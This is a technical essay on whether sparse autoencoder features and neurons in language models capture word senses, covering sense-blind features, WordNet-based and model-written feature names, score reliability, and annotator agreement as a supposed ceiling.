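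The result also held on CoarseWSD-20, a set of Wikipedia sentences with 20 ambiguous nouns, so it isn't specific to SemCor's 1960s texts. Ait Hou and Hwa also report that removing 20 dimensions associated with word identity, at most 1% of the total, shrank the gap between same-word and same-meaning pairs by more than half. But the changes they list, a rise in same-word similarity and a fall in same-meaning similarity, would widen the gap.

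About 57% of input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word, but the dataset was made up of ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for word identity, they reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that standard scores had flagged as polysemantic, a range they describe as a conservative lower bound.

### What "blending senses" means

Ait Hou and Hwa also report that 18–36% of SAE features blend both senses of a word. They examined SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 features for GPT-2, and with 65,000 features for Pythia-410M. A feature was active for a word if it fired on more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of two senses. They counted it as "sense-blind" if it fired for both senses and Cohen's d was below 0.5, where

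$$d = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

is the difference between the feature's average strengths for the two senses, divided by their pooled standard deviation.

| GPT-2 layer | 32,000 features | 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

Quadrupling the number of features didn't reduce the proportion overall. For Pythia-410M it was 19–36%.

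Features that blend senses make up 18–36% of those active for a typical ambiguous word, not 18–36% of the SAE's whole dictionary. A feature counts once for every word that activates it. At layer 8 of the smaller GPT-2 SAE, the average word has 18.6 active features, of which 2.7 are sense-blind. Over 407 words, that makes about 1,100 sense-blind cases. Feature 5132 is sense-blind for 232 words, so it accounts for about a fifth of them.

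This feature, which Ait Hou and Hwa say encodes word form, probably responds to something much more general. It is active on 47.5% of all inputs, and its 232 words include "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell", so it can't be identifying any particular word. "Sense-blind" is a better description than "blended", because the test shows only that a feature fails to separate two senses. A feature for plural nouns would also be sense-blind for many words, and it would be odd to say that it blends their meanings.

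The classification is also noisy. With about ten sentences per sense, the standard error of d is around 0.45. A feature with a true d of 0.8 would fall below the 0.5 threshold roughly a quarter of the time, and one with no true difference would exceed it about as often. Mislabelled sentences make features look more sense-blind. If 10% of the sentences for each sense belong to the other, the difference between the averages shrinks by a fifth, enough to bring a d of 0.6 below the threshold.

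Ait Hou and Hwa tried to avoid senses with similar meanings by requiring a word's senses to be far apart in WordNet's hierarchy. They also removed 31 common verbs such as "say". But verbs make up 62% of the words, and verb senses with similar meanings can still be far apart in the hierarchy. For example, the three senses of "play" that Palmer and colleagues merged could probably pass the filter. A feature that responded equally to all three would count as sense-blind by this definition.

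Experiments on individual neurons give some support to the distinction between sense-blind and sense-selective units. Ait Hou and Hwa called a neuron sense-selective if d was above 2, which was true of fewer than 1% of neurons in GPT-2. They then disabled selected neurons by replacing their activations with their averages, and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of the model's error in predicting text. Disabling neurons selective for one sense of a word raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. For neurons selective for the other sense, the figures were 0.55 and −0.10. Disabling sense-blind neurons had little effect on either set of sentences.

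However, neurons that are individually sense-blind can still carry information about senses together, because small differences across many neurons can add up to a clear one. On CoarseWSD-20, a classifier trained on the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons was 89.8% accurate, while one trained on sense-blind neurons was 83.6% accurate. SAE features could also carry information jointly, so the proportion of sense-blind features doesn't measure how well the SAE as a whole separates senses.

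### Combining several features

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tests groups of features. The method splits the score a model gives a word into contributions from sparse features. For each sense, it selects the eight features whose average contribution in labelled training sentences differs most between that sense and the others. It labels a new sentence with the sense whose eight features have the largest total contribution.

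Accuracy on new CoarseWSD-20 sentences was between 79.8% and 92.3% in three models, and a control with shuffled labels did worse. These results look much better than PS-Eval's, but the task is different because the method uses sense labels to choose its features and covers only 20 nouns. The results show that a small group of features can separate senses, but a group of eight can do this even if none of them could be accurately labelled with the sense on its own.

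Changing how an SAE is trained may produce cleaner individual features. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a penalty for features that can be broken down into others. An ordinary SAE had one feature for "too" in both "it was too hot" and "me too", while the SAE with the penalty had a separate feature for each. The ordinary SAE also had one feature for "cookies" in both recipes and web technology. These are selected examples, and the two uses of each word are easy to tell apart. Close senses, such as those of "say", would be a harder test of the penalty, and that test would need labels that annotators agree on.

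## How a feature is given a name, and how stable the name is

A feature that clearly separates two uses of a word still needs a name. Researchers can pick one from a fixed inventory such as WordNet, or have a language model write a description. A WordNet name has a set definition, but it depends on sense labels. A written description can fit features that WordNet has no entry for, but it's harder to tell when it is too broad or too narrow.

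### Choosing a name from WordNet

To name a feature after a synset, a researcher could proceed like this:

1. Collect words in context on which the feature is active, and others on which it's inactive.
2. Assign a synset to each word.
3. List these synsets and all their ancestors as candidate names. A candidate covers a word if the word's synset is the candidate itself or lies below it.
4. Choose the candidate that best covers the active words and leaves out the inactive ones, for example the one with the highest F1.

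A simpler rule ignores the inactive words and chooses the lowest synset that covers every active one. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, used this rule on image classifiers. They grouped a classifier's categories into a tree, based on how similar the model's weights for them were, and named each branching point after the first WordNet ancestor its categories shared. In their example, the point that joins "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal". (WordNet has a lower shared ancestor, "carnivore".)

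The model's groups of output categories don't always have a WordNet name. Wan and colleagues mention pencils and wires, which are both cylindrical, and fish and boats, which both belong in water. On a set of 200 image categories, a tree that followed WordNet's hierarchy was 60.3% accurate, compared with 64.2% for one built from the model's weights. Because the names describe groups of output categories, they are a precedent for the naming rule but not for naming single neurons or SAE features.

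The shared-ancestor rule is very sensitive to sense labels. Suppose a feature is active on "lawn", "campus", "paddy", and "fields" in the sentence about an ancient stone church amid the fields. WordNet lists lawns, campuses and paddies as kinds of enclosed field. The lexEN label for "fields" is also enclosed land, so the feature's name is "field" in that sense. But the earlier label for "fields" was level open land, which WordNet puts under the solid part of the earth's surface. Enclosed fields come under tract, geographical area, region and location, so the two chains first meet at "physical object". Using the earlier label for that one word therefore moves the feature's name up five levels, to a synset that also covers horses and hammers.

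Scoring the candidates against inactive words gives some protection against labels that are too broad. Suppose the feature is inactive on "bridge", "horse", "hammer" and "theory". The earlier label, "field", covers three of the four active words and no inactive ones, for an F1 of 0.86. "Physical object" covers all four active words but also three inactive ones, for an F1 of 0.73, so the name stays "field".

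However, when two candidates are close, one label can still move the name sideways. Take another feature that is active on a farmer's "field", on the church's "fields" and on a "plain", and inactive on the same four words as before:

| Candidate name | F1 if the church's fields are level open land | F1 if they are enclosed land |
|---|---|---|
| field (enclosed land) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| plain (level open land) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
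| physical object | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In this table, ties go to the most specific synset. Without that rule, "tract" and "location" would be as good a choice as "field", because none of the inactive words is a kind of location. The choice of inactive words matters as much as the labels. If "bridge", "horse" and "hammer" were replaced with abstract nouns such as "hope", "physical object" would have an F1 of 1 with either label.

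### Searching for neurons that match a sense

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, started with a WordNet sense and looked for the neuron in a language model that best detected it, rather than starting with a neuron and looking for a sense to describe it. They used sentences from OneSec, each of which has one word labelled with a WordNet sense key. For each neuron, they ranked the sentences by the neuron's highest output anywhere in the sentence. They scored the ranking with average precision, which is 1 if every sentence with the target sense ranks above every sentence without it.

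The test had two versions. In the first, with 1,344 senses, the other sentences didn't contain the word. In the second, with 297 senses, the other sentences contained the word with a different meaning.

Only the second version tests for a sense, because in the first, a neuron that detected the string "note" would get a perfect score for "note" as a reminder. In RoBERTa-Large, nearly all the senses in the first version had a neuron with an average precision above 0.90, while results for the second varied widely. GPT-2 Large had a neuron above the pass mark for 202 of the 1,344 senses in the first version but only 10 of the 297 in the second, even though the second had a lower pass mark (0.985 instead of 0.997). No model had a neuron above the pass mark for more than 17 of the 297 senses.

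Suau and colleagues chose the thresholds that best predicted a model's performance on other tasks, so the thresholds don't show when a sense name becomes accurate. The sense labels in OneSec are also a weakness, because they were assigned automatically on the assumption that a word keeps one sense within a Wikipedia category. A neuron that detected the topic of a page could therefore look like a sense detector.

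A follow-up, *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021), reports a best average precision of 0.99 for "one" as a number and 0.88 for "one" as a single person or thing. The number sense is therefore easier to detect among sentences about other words. But the test didn't compare the two senses with each other, so it doesn't show that any neuron can distinguish them.

Suau and colleagues also forced the 50 neurons that best detected the sport of football to be active while GPT-2 Large continued their paper's abstract. The continuation mentions a coach, passing, shooting, throwing and catching. This is good evidence that the neurons are related to sport, but the text would fit basketball just as well, so the name "football" may be too narrow.

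The name a neuron gets can also depend on whether the search starts from a sense or from the neuron. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and a neuron as the set of inputs that activate it. In their illustration, three neurons are active on every picture of a tiger, but one of them is also active on cars. A search for tiger neurons would find this neuron, yet "tiger" would be a poor name for it. They add that a neuron can seem to mix several concepts simply because people have no single word for the set of inputs that activate it.

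### Having a language model write the name

In automated interpretation, a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of what they have in common. Another model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on held-out text, which the first model didn't see. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four ways to score the predictions:

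- In simulation, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation with the real values.
- In detection, the model decides which passages activate the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks an activating passage above a non-activating one.
- Fuzzing is similar, but the model judges whether marked tokens within a passage are ones that activate the feature.
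- For purity, the model rates how well natural passages match the described concept, and average precision measures whether the best matches activate the feature most.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a simpler check on features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Another Claude model compared each feature's description with text that activated the feature, and rated the text from 0 (the description is irrelevant to it) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies it). These ratings test whether the described concept is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present.

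A description can score well even if it is too broad or too narrow. Suppose a feature is active only on paddy fields. A model could use either "paddy field" or "farmland" to separate the feature's activating passages from random web text, and both descriptions could get a perfect detection score. The test wouldn't show that the feature is inactive on wheat fields. Conversely, if a feature is active on all farmland but most strongly on paddies, "paddy field" could get a perfect score in a test that uses only the strongest activations.

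Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, test a description's limits more directly. A language model writes some prompts that fit the description and some that fall just outside it. Coverage is the share of the fitting prompts that activate the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of the other prompts that don't. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two. If the model wrote ten prompts for "farmland" and only two were about paddies, the paddy feature would have a coverage of 0.2. Even with perfect boundary rejection, the input score for "farmland" would be only 0.33.

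Liu and colleagues built a system that revises a description when it fails these tests. Across 250 features from Google's Gemma 2 2B, revision raised average coverage from 0.87 to 0.94 and boundary rejection from 0.80 to 0.93. Many first descriptions therefore had the wrong boundaries. The tests find only the errors that their prompts cover.

A description can score perfectly and still leave out a word that often activates the feature. For one feature, most of the activating tokens in the examples from ordinary text on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features, were the English word "the". When Liu and colleagues ran each token in the model's vocabulary through the model separately, they also found strong activity on Italian words for "in the", such as "nel" and "nella". The description "Italian prepositional articles" had perfect coverage and boundary rejection, even though it leaves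 out "the". Coverage measures only whether text that fits the description activates the feature, so it doesn't fall when the description omits other text that activates it.

A feature's effects may also suggest a different name from the text that activates it. One Gemma 2 feature is active on text about tourism, but increasing its strength makes the model more likely to write "Malibu", "Kauai" or "Puglia". Of 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both input and output, Liu and colleagues classified 70.7% as having different meanings on the two sides. They could see a connection between the meanings for most of these, but not for one in fourteen of the 215, including a feature that is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

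### How far scores depend on the procedure

If description scores measured a stable property of each feature, small changes in procedure should have little effect on them. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this on about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the collection of text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions.

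They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score when the procedure changes. Van der Ben and colleagues count values above 0.75 as good and below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia and then Apertus:

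| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

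Rewording a description changed the scores fairly little, except in fuzzing, while changing the text or the random draw changed them a lot. Some features may really be easier to describe on one kind of text, such as computer code, but that can't explain why a new random draw from the same text had such a large effect.

Averaging over several draws would help. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result on repeated measurements, if one draw has an ICC of 0.18, researchers would need to average about 14 draws to reach 0.75. For simulation and purity, the ICC is so close to zero that averaging may not be practical.

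This problem is not visible in averages over all features. On Pythia, mean detection scores for the four text collections were all between 0.655 and 0.688, yet the ten highest-scoring features on one random draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest-scoring on another. The procedure also affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

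ICC can also be low because the features are all about equally easy to describe, just as kappa can be low when one sense is much more common than the others. Either way, a single score is weak evidence that one feature has a better name than another.

The study examined the scores that language models gave to descriptions. It didn't measure whether people agreed about the descriptions, or whether the scores reflect how interpretable a feature is. The descriptions of a feature stayed similar even when its scores changed, according to automatic measures of text similarity. This is mildly reassuring, but "farmland" and "paddy field" would probably also count as similar on those measures, so the descriptions could still differ in how much they cover.

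### Whether people agree on a description

Liu and colleagues had two researchers with SAE experience independently judge 40 features. For each feature, the researchers read descriptions of the text that activates it and of its effect on the output, along with an explanation of how the two are connected. They rated the explanation's plausibility from 1 to 5 and classified the relation between input and output as an equivalence, a shift between connected meanings, or a break with no clear connection.

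| Judgment | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | 0.841, with partial credit for near misses |
| Plausibility of at least 4 | 92.5% | 0.826 |
| Equivalent, shift or break | 70.0% | 0.576 |

The kappas of 0.826 and 0.576 use the same formula, so partial credit doesn't explain the gap. But with only 40 features, the 95% confidence interval for 0.576 runs from about 0.38 to 0.78, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

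Judging by the published figures, the researchers also seem to have distinguished between the three relations differently. Agreement of 70% and a kappa of 0.576 imply chance agreement of about 0.29. If both researchers had used the three labels at the same rates, chance agreement would have been at least 0.33, so one of them must have used some labels more often than the other. The finding that 70.7% of features have different input and output meanings depends on the same distinctions, so other judges might well have found a different percentage.

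People probably agree more about plausibility because two people can both find an explanation plausible without thinking it's the best one, and they might have found a broader or narrower one just as plausible. To measure agreement on names, researchers would need to have people describe the features independently or choose between several descriptions. Neither judgment in the table is about word senses, so these kappas can't be compared with those for annotators using WordNet.

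### Features that don't correspond to a sense

Some features can't have an accurate sense name because they respond to something other than word meaning. Liu and colleagues found that features in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B often detect parts of words, capital letters, punctuation or word endings. The words "the" and "nella", which share a feature, do have meanings, but WordNet has no entries for articles or prepositions.

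*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) lists descriptions of 25 randomly chosen features from five layers of the same model. Several features from the first layer could fit a noun synset, including those for salt, roofs and air conditioning systems. Most descriptions from the later layers refer to a topic or a kind of text, such as legal case information, video compression standards or comments in computer code. A feature for legal case information could be active on "court", "filed" and a date, which share no sense.

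Even the simple descriptions don't specify a sense. "References to salt in various contexts" could describe a feature for the seasoning, for the class of chemical compounds, or for the word "salt" in any sense. WordNet lists the first two as separate senses. Such a description can be written without choosing a sense, as annotators would have to, but it gives less information about the feature.

Sometimes a model's activations distinguish a sense, but no single feature does. Suppose the activations for lawns, paddies and campuses have the values 1, 2 and 3 along some direction. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a cut-off, so here any feature that is active for paddies is also active for lawns or campuses. Two features, one active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, can pick out paddies, because only paddies activate both. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They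 also show that if some lawns lie between paddies, no combination of ReLU features that must all be active can separate the two perfectly. This makes it difficult to separate a narrow concept from the rest of a broader one.

### Features that change with the dictionary

Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a mathematics feature that becomes separate features for algebra, geometry and other branches. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but doesn't activate on some inputs that fit it. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" might be inactive on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead.

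The usual sparsity penalty favours leaving the general field feature inactive on paddies. Suppose the activation for "paddy" is the sum of 3 units in a direction for fields in general and 4 units in a perpendicular direction for what is special about paddies. An SAE can reconstruct it equally well with two features, for a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, or with one feature that points along the combined direction, for a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. TopK has a similar bias, because the combined feature takes up only one of the k places for active features.

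Absorption is a particular problem for names based on a shared ancestor. If one feature is named "field" and another "paddy field", the first should be active whenever the second is. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) measure the probability that the parent feature is active when the child is. They also check for a softer kind of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens. In SAEs trained on images, both kinds systematically damaged the hierarchy. With strong absorption, the accurate name for the parent would be "field, except for paddies", which has no WordNet synset.

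The number of features is another difficulty. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves almost 12 million that were. WordNet 3.0 has about 118,000 synsets, roughly one for every hundred of these active features, so most of the features would have to share a name or be given one that is too broad.

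A feature may also fail to appear when researchers train the SAE again. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and matched their features one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features had a close match after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations almost as well, and the descriptions of their features sometimes scored higher. A feature can therefore have a high-scoring description in one SAE and no close match in another.

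These percentages show the effect of using less data, but the random starting point also matters. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points learned substantially different features. They also cite a later study in which Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and fell into groups that together covered much the same directions in each training run. This suggests that the SAEs find similar information but divide it differently among their features.

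A feature's name could be more stable than its direction, because two features that point in somewhat different directions might still be active on nearly the same words and so should get the same name. Researchers could check this by naming the features of each SAE separately and comparing the names.

### Holism about meaning

According to holism, an expression gets its meaning from its relations to other expressions. Grindrod thinks language models fit holism because they represent words with similar meanings close together in a space. SAE features suggest an alternative, which he calls the feature composition view, in which a word's meaning is built from simpler parts. For example, "king" might combine features for masculine, royal and leader. In "toy lion", the word "lion" might lose the feature for ferocious and gain one for cuddly.

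One argument for composition is that an SAE can rebuild an activation by adding up features. Grindrod replies that this doesn't make the features parts of a meaning. If someone printed every English word on paper and cut the sheets into ten columns, the strips could be reused to rebuild many words, but they wouldn't be units of meaning. Unlike the strips, many SAE features are interpretable, and he accepts that this counts in favour of the composition view.

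He then looks at actual features. In an SAE for a one-layer model, four features had a noticeable effect on "growing" in the *Moby Dick* phrase "growing grim about the mouth":

| Feature | Strength, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| forms of the word "grow" | 45% |
| first-person text | 15% |
| words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| verbs involving the body | 8% |

Most of the word's meaning seems to be in the first feature, and the others add grammar and context, so together they don't look like a definition made of simpler meanings. The first feature doesn't isolate a single sense either. According to its automatic description, it is most active on literal increases in size or quantity, but it is also active here on "growing grim", where "growing" means "becoming", a separate sense in WordNet.

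Grindrod also argues that larger SAEs move further from basic meanings. A small SAE might have features for red, blue, green, circle and square, while a larger one has a feature for each combination of colour and shape, so only one feature needs to be active at a time. Absorption creates similarly unnatural features. He concludes that features are more like extra words than parts of words, and that they can join words in a network of similarities.

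Labelling features with word senses requires the features to be countable, but there are infinitely many directions between any two features. Grindrod responds that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. That is convincing for concepts so unrelated, but less so for closely related senses, where some lexicographers doubt that there are separate meanings to count.

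The best reply to his argument is that splitting and absorption may come from how researchers train SAEs rather than from how language models represent meaning. Jin and colleagues don't discuss holism, but their results support this reply. They added a penalty for using several similar features to represent one concept across a batch of examples, and reported less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction. If a change in training can remove these unnatural units, their presence in ordinary SAEs is weak evidence against composition.

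Grindrod partly anticipates this reply. He looked at features from Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to make some features more general, and still found few that looked like basic meanings. The most general group included forms of the verb "to be", mathematical notation and database terms. So the reply weakens his case against composition, but it doesn't provide evidence that word meanings are made of features.

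## Telling label disagreement apart from a failure of the feature

A feature can score badly against sense labels because the feature is poor or because the labels are. One common approach treats agreement between annotators as a ceiling on the feature's score. On this view, if two people choose the same sense in 68% of sentences, a feature that matches the labels 68% of the time is as good as it can be.

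### Why agreement isn't a ceiling

Suppose three annotators choose between two senses, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two of them agree if they are both right or both wrong:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

A feature that always identifies the right sense will match any one annotator 80% of the time, which is more than 68%. The majority of three annotators is right more often than any one of them, as in the earlier voting example, so the perfect feature would match the majority label 89.6% of the time. With five annotators, it would match 94.2% of the time. A feature that scored 68% against the three-person majority would therefore be far from perfect. If its errors were independent of the labels' errors, it would be right only about 73% of the time.

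The ceiling argument confuses how often annotators are right with how often they agree. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes the two because only agreement can be observed. It also argues that a system's score against combined labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy. When there are two possible labels and errors are independent, this holds for any feature that is right more than half the time.

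*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used a simulation to test whether agreement between annotators limits how well a classifier can do. Two annotators followed the same rule with some randomness, and each labelled half of 1,000 training items. A simple classifier learned from both halves. On new items, its average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while their kappa with each other was 0.16. The classifier did better because it had learned the rule without the randomness.

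They then gave the annotators different thresholds, made their answers more consistent, and hid from the classifier some of the information the annotators used. The classifier still scored higher than the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. All eight exceptions involved hidden information, and in seven of them the classifier's answers were also partly random.

A feature's activation can lack the information needed to identify a word's sense. In the lexEN sentence about a "study", for example, the deciding evidence came after the word, so GPT-2's activation at that word couldn't include it.

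Real systems have also scored higher than annotators' agreement with each other, the supposed ceiling. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 such systems, on tasks from labelling clinical notes to detecting deception.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

The 89.6% depends on annotators making mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 10% of sentences mislead all three annotators, and that they make enough independent mistakes on the rest for each to be right 80% of the time overall. The table compares this with the two extremes:

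| Errors | Two annotators agree | Perfect feature's score against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| all independent | 68% | 89.6% |
| half shared | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| all shared | 100% | 80% |

As the annotators share more mistakes, their agreement rises and the perfect feature's score falls. A good feature can therefore score either above or below the annotators' agreement.

In the middle row, a feature that was wrong on exactly the misleading sentences would score 96.9%, ten points more than the perfect feature. This could happen if both the annotators and the feature favoured a word's first WordNet sense. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) similarly warns that a classifier which outperforms a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset. This is compatible with Richie and colleagues' result, because a system can beat human agreement either by being more accurate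 than the annotators or by copying their mistakes, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

Word sense disambiguation had a supposed ceiling of 80%. According to Maru and colleagues, researchers often reported this figure as human performance because it was the highest annotator agreement on record. *Recent Trends in Word Sense Disambiguation* (Bevilacqua, Pasini and colleagues, 2021) describes newer systems as having breached this "glass ceiling". The figure was never a fixed property of the task, since the SemCor and DSO teams agreed on 57% of sentences, the Senseval-2 verb annotators agreed on 71%, and GPT-5.5 now scores 95.6% on lexEN.

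Still, passing 80% didn't make a system as good as a person. ESCHER had an F1 score of 80.7 on the original test collection, but it labelled "wind" as moving air in a sentence about banks battling a "strong wind". Another system that scored above 80 labelled "a couple" as a small indefinite number when it referred to two therapy clients. ESCHER scored only 55.2 on items whose correct answer wasn't WordNet's first sense.

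### How much of a low score the labels could explain

A test like PS-Eval might have 100 sentence pairs labelled "different meaning". A feature passes a pair if it separates the two uses of the word, and its specificity is the share of these pairs that it passes. If a fresh panel of annotators judged that the word has the same meaning in 15 of the pairs, a feature that matched the panel exactly would pass the other 85, for a specificity of 0.85. If the measured specificity is 0.60, label disagreement can account for at most 0.15 of the 0.40 shortfall, leaving at least 0.25 unexplained.

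The 0.25 is a minimum because subtraction doesn't show which pairs the feature failed on. If its 40 failures include all 15 pairs that the panel called the same, it failed on 25 of the 85 pairs the panel called different, and its specificity against the panel is 0.71. If they include none of those 15, it failed on 40 of the 85, and its specificity is 0.53. Researchers can find the actual figure by scoring the feature directly on the pairs that the panel judged.

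The calculation also assumes that the panel is right. If each of its three members is independently wrong 20% of the time, their majority will be wrong on 10.4% of pairs. The panel would then call 15% of pairs the same when only about 6% really were, and the unexplained part would be about 0.34. A second panel would help check this. If both panels pick out the same pairs, those labels are doubtful, but if they pick out different pairs, much of the 15% is probably the panels' own error. Neither result would reveal a mistake that both panels share with the dictionary.

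The panel also needs to judge a random sample of pairs. If it sees only the pairs where the feature disagrees with the label, it will miss label errors that make the feature look correct when it is wrong. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in lexEN, where every correction moved a label towards an answer that at least one leading model gave. Sample size also limits precision. With 200 pairs for the panel and 500 for the feature, the 95% interval for the unexplained 0.25 would be roughly 0.18 to 0.32.

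The 15% is invented. The 80% agreement that Hauer and Kondrak report for Word-in-Context (WiC) can't replace it, because that figure isn't a label error rate and it covers "same" and "different" pairs together. Even so, label errors alone seem unlikely to explain the specificity of 0.38 that Minegishi and colleagues measured for an SAE on GPT-2 small. That would require 62% of the "different" pairs to have the same meaning, even though WiC's creators had already removed many close senses. The rest of the shortfall could be due to the SAE or to PS-Eval using only the single strongest feature.

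### Collecting several labels for each item

If several annotators label each item independently, researchers can score a feature separately on items where the annotators agree and items where they don't. Frequent errors on unanimous items suggest that the feature is at fault, unless the annotators share a mistake. If the errors occur mostly on split items, the labels may be the problem, but this evidence is weaker because a vague sentence may be hard for both people and models. Researchers can then check whether the feature's answer matches any annotator's. If it often matches the minority label, many of its errors are probably defensible alternatives.

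Three annotators are too few to sort items reliably. If 60% of people would choose one sense and 40% the other, three annotators would be unanimous 28% of the time, while ten would be unanimous less than 1% of the time.

Ait Hou and Hwa used single SemCor labels, and PS-Eval uses one WiC label per pair, so neither study can tell label disagreement apart from a failure of the feature. Passonneau and Carpenter's crowd labels and the lexicographers' published choices for lexEN would make this possible for some words.

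### Scoring against the spread of answers

Instead of reducing the labels to one answer, researchers can compare a probe's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each sense. *Multiplicity and word sense* compares distributions of this kind between annotators. For a probe, let $p_k$ be the share of annotators who chose sense k and $q_k$ the probability that the probe gives it. The probe's cross-entropy loss has two parts:

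$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k + \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The first term on the right is the annotators' disagreement, which no probe can reduce. The second is the probe's excess loss, which is zero only if its probabilities match the share of annotators who chose each sense.

For the "fundamental insights" into cancer, splitting the vote of the lexicographer who chose both senses gives "far-reaching" and "basic" a share of one half each. Compare a probe that gives each sense a probability of 0.5 with one that gives "far-reaching" 0.95:

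| | Even probe | Confident probe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the only label is "far-reaching" | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Loss against the lexicographers' shares | 0.69 | 1.52 |
| Excess loss | 0 | 0.83 |

The confident probe scores much better than the even probe against a single label, but worse against the share of lexicographers who chose each sense, where the even probe has no excess loss. If a probe loses points on single labels but has little excess loss, the labels are the likely cause. A large excess loss suggests a problem with the probe or the activations, especially when it occurs on items where annotators are unanimous.

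An SAE feature outputs a strength rather than a probability, so a researcher would first have to use separate sentences to fit a curve that converts strengths into probabilities. The share of annotators who choose each sense also depends on their habits, not just on the sentence. If one of three annotators always chooses sense 1, a two-to-one split may not be evidence of ambiguity. A Dawid–Skene model can estimate such habits, but it assumes a single true sense, so it would hide the ambiguity that this method is meant to preserve.

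### Comparing homonyms with close senses

People rarely confuse a river bank with a financial bank, so if a feature fails to separate them, label disagreement is unlikely to be the reason. If a feature separates homonyms but not the senses of "say", the labels may be unreliable, or the model may not represent the finer distinction. Testing the feature on close senses that annotators do agree on would help to show which. For example, all three lexicographers distinguished calling the faithful to evensong from calling a meeting. If the feature also fails on senses like these, the problem is more likely to be in the feature or the model.

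Ait Hou and Hwa tested only senses that are far apart in WordNet's hierarchy. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same synset, their 407 pairs ranged from 0.10 to 0.22. They report that changing the maximum allowed similarity from 0.35 to 0.65 didn't affect the order of their results. But all 407 pairs were already below 0.35, so the check provides little evidence about close senses.

In their comparison of nouns and verbs in GPT-2, two uses of a word were more similar on average when they had the same sense, and this gap was larger for nouns. The model may separate noun senses better, or SemCor's noun labels may be more accurate. If a share $e$ of the uses labelled with each of two senses actually has the other sense, the measured gap shrinks to $(1-2e)^2$ of its true size. With hypothetical error rates of 10% for nouns and 20% for verbs, the gaps would shrink to 64% and 36% of their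 true sizes, so nouns would seem better separated even if the true gaps were equal.

### Regrading with broader senses

Regrading a feature with broader senses shows whether its errors are confusions between close meanings. Comparing the result with random groupings of the senses shows how much of any improvement comes just from having fewer categories.

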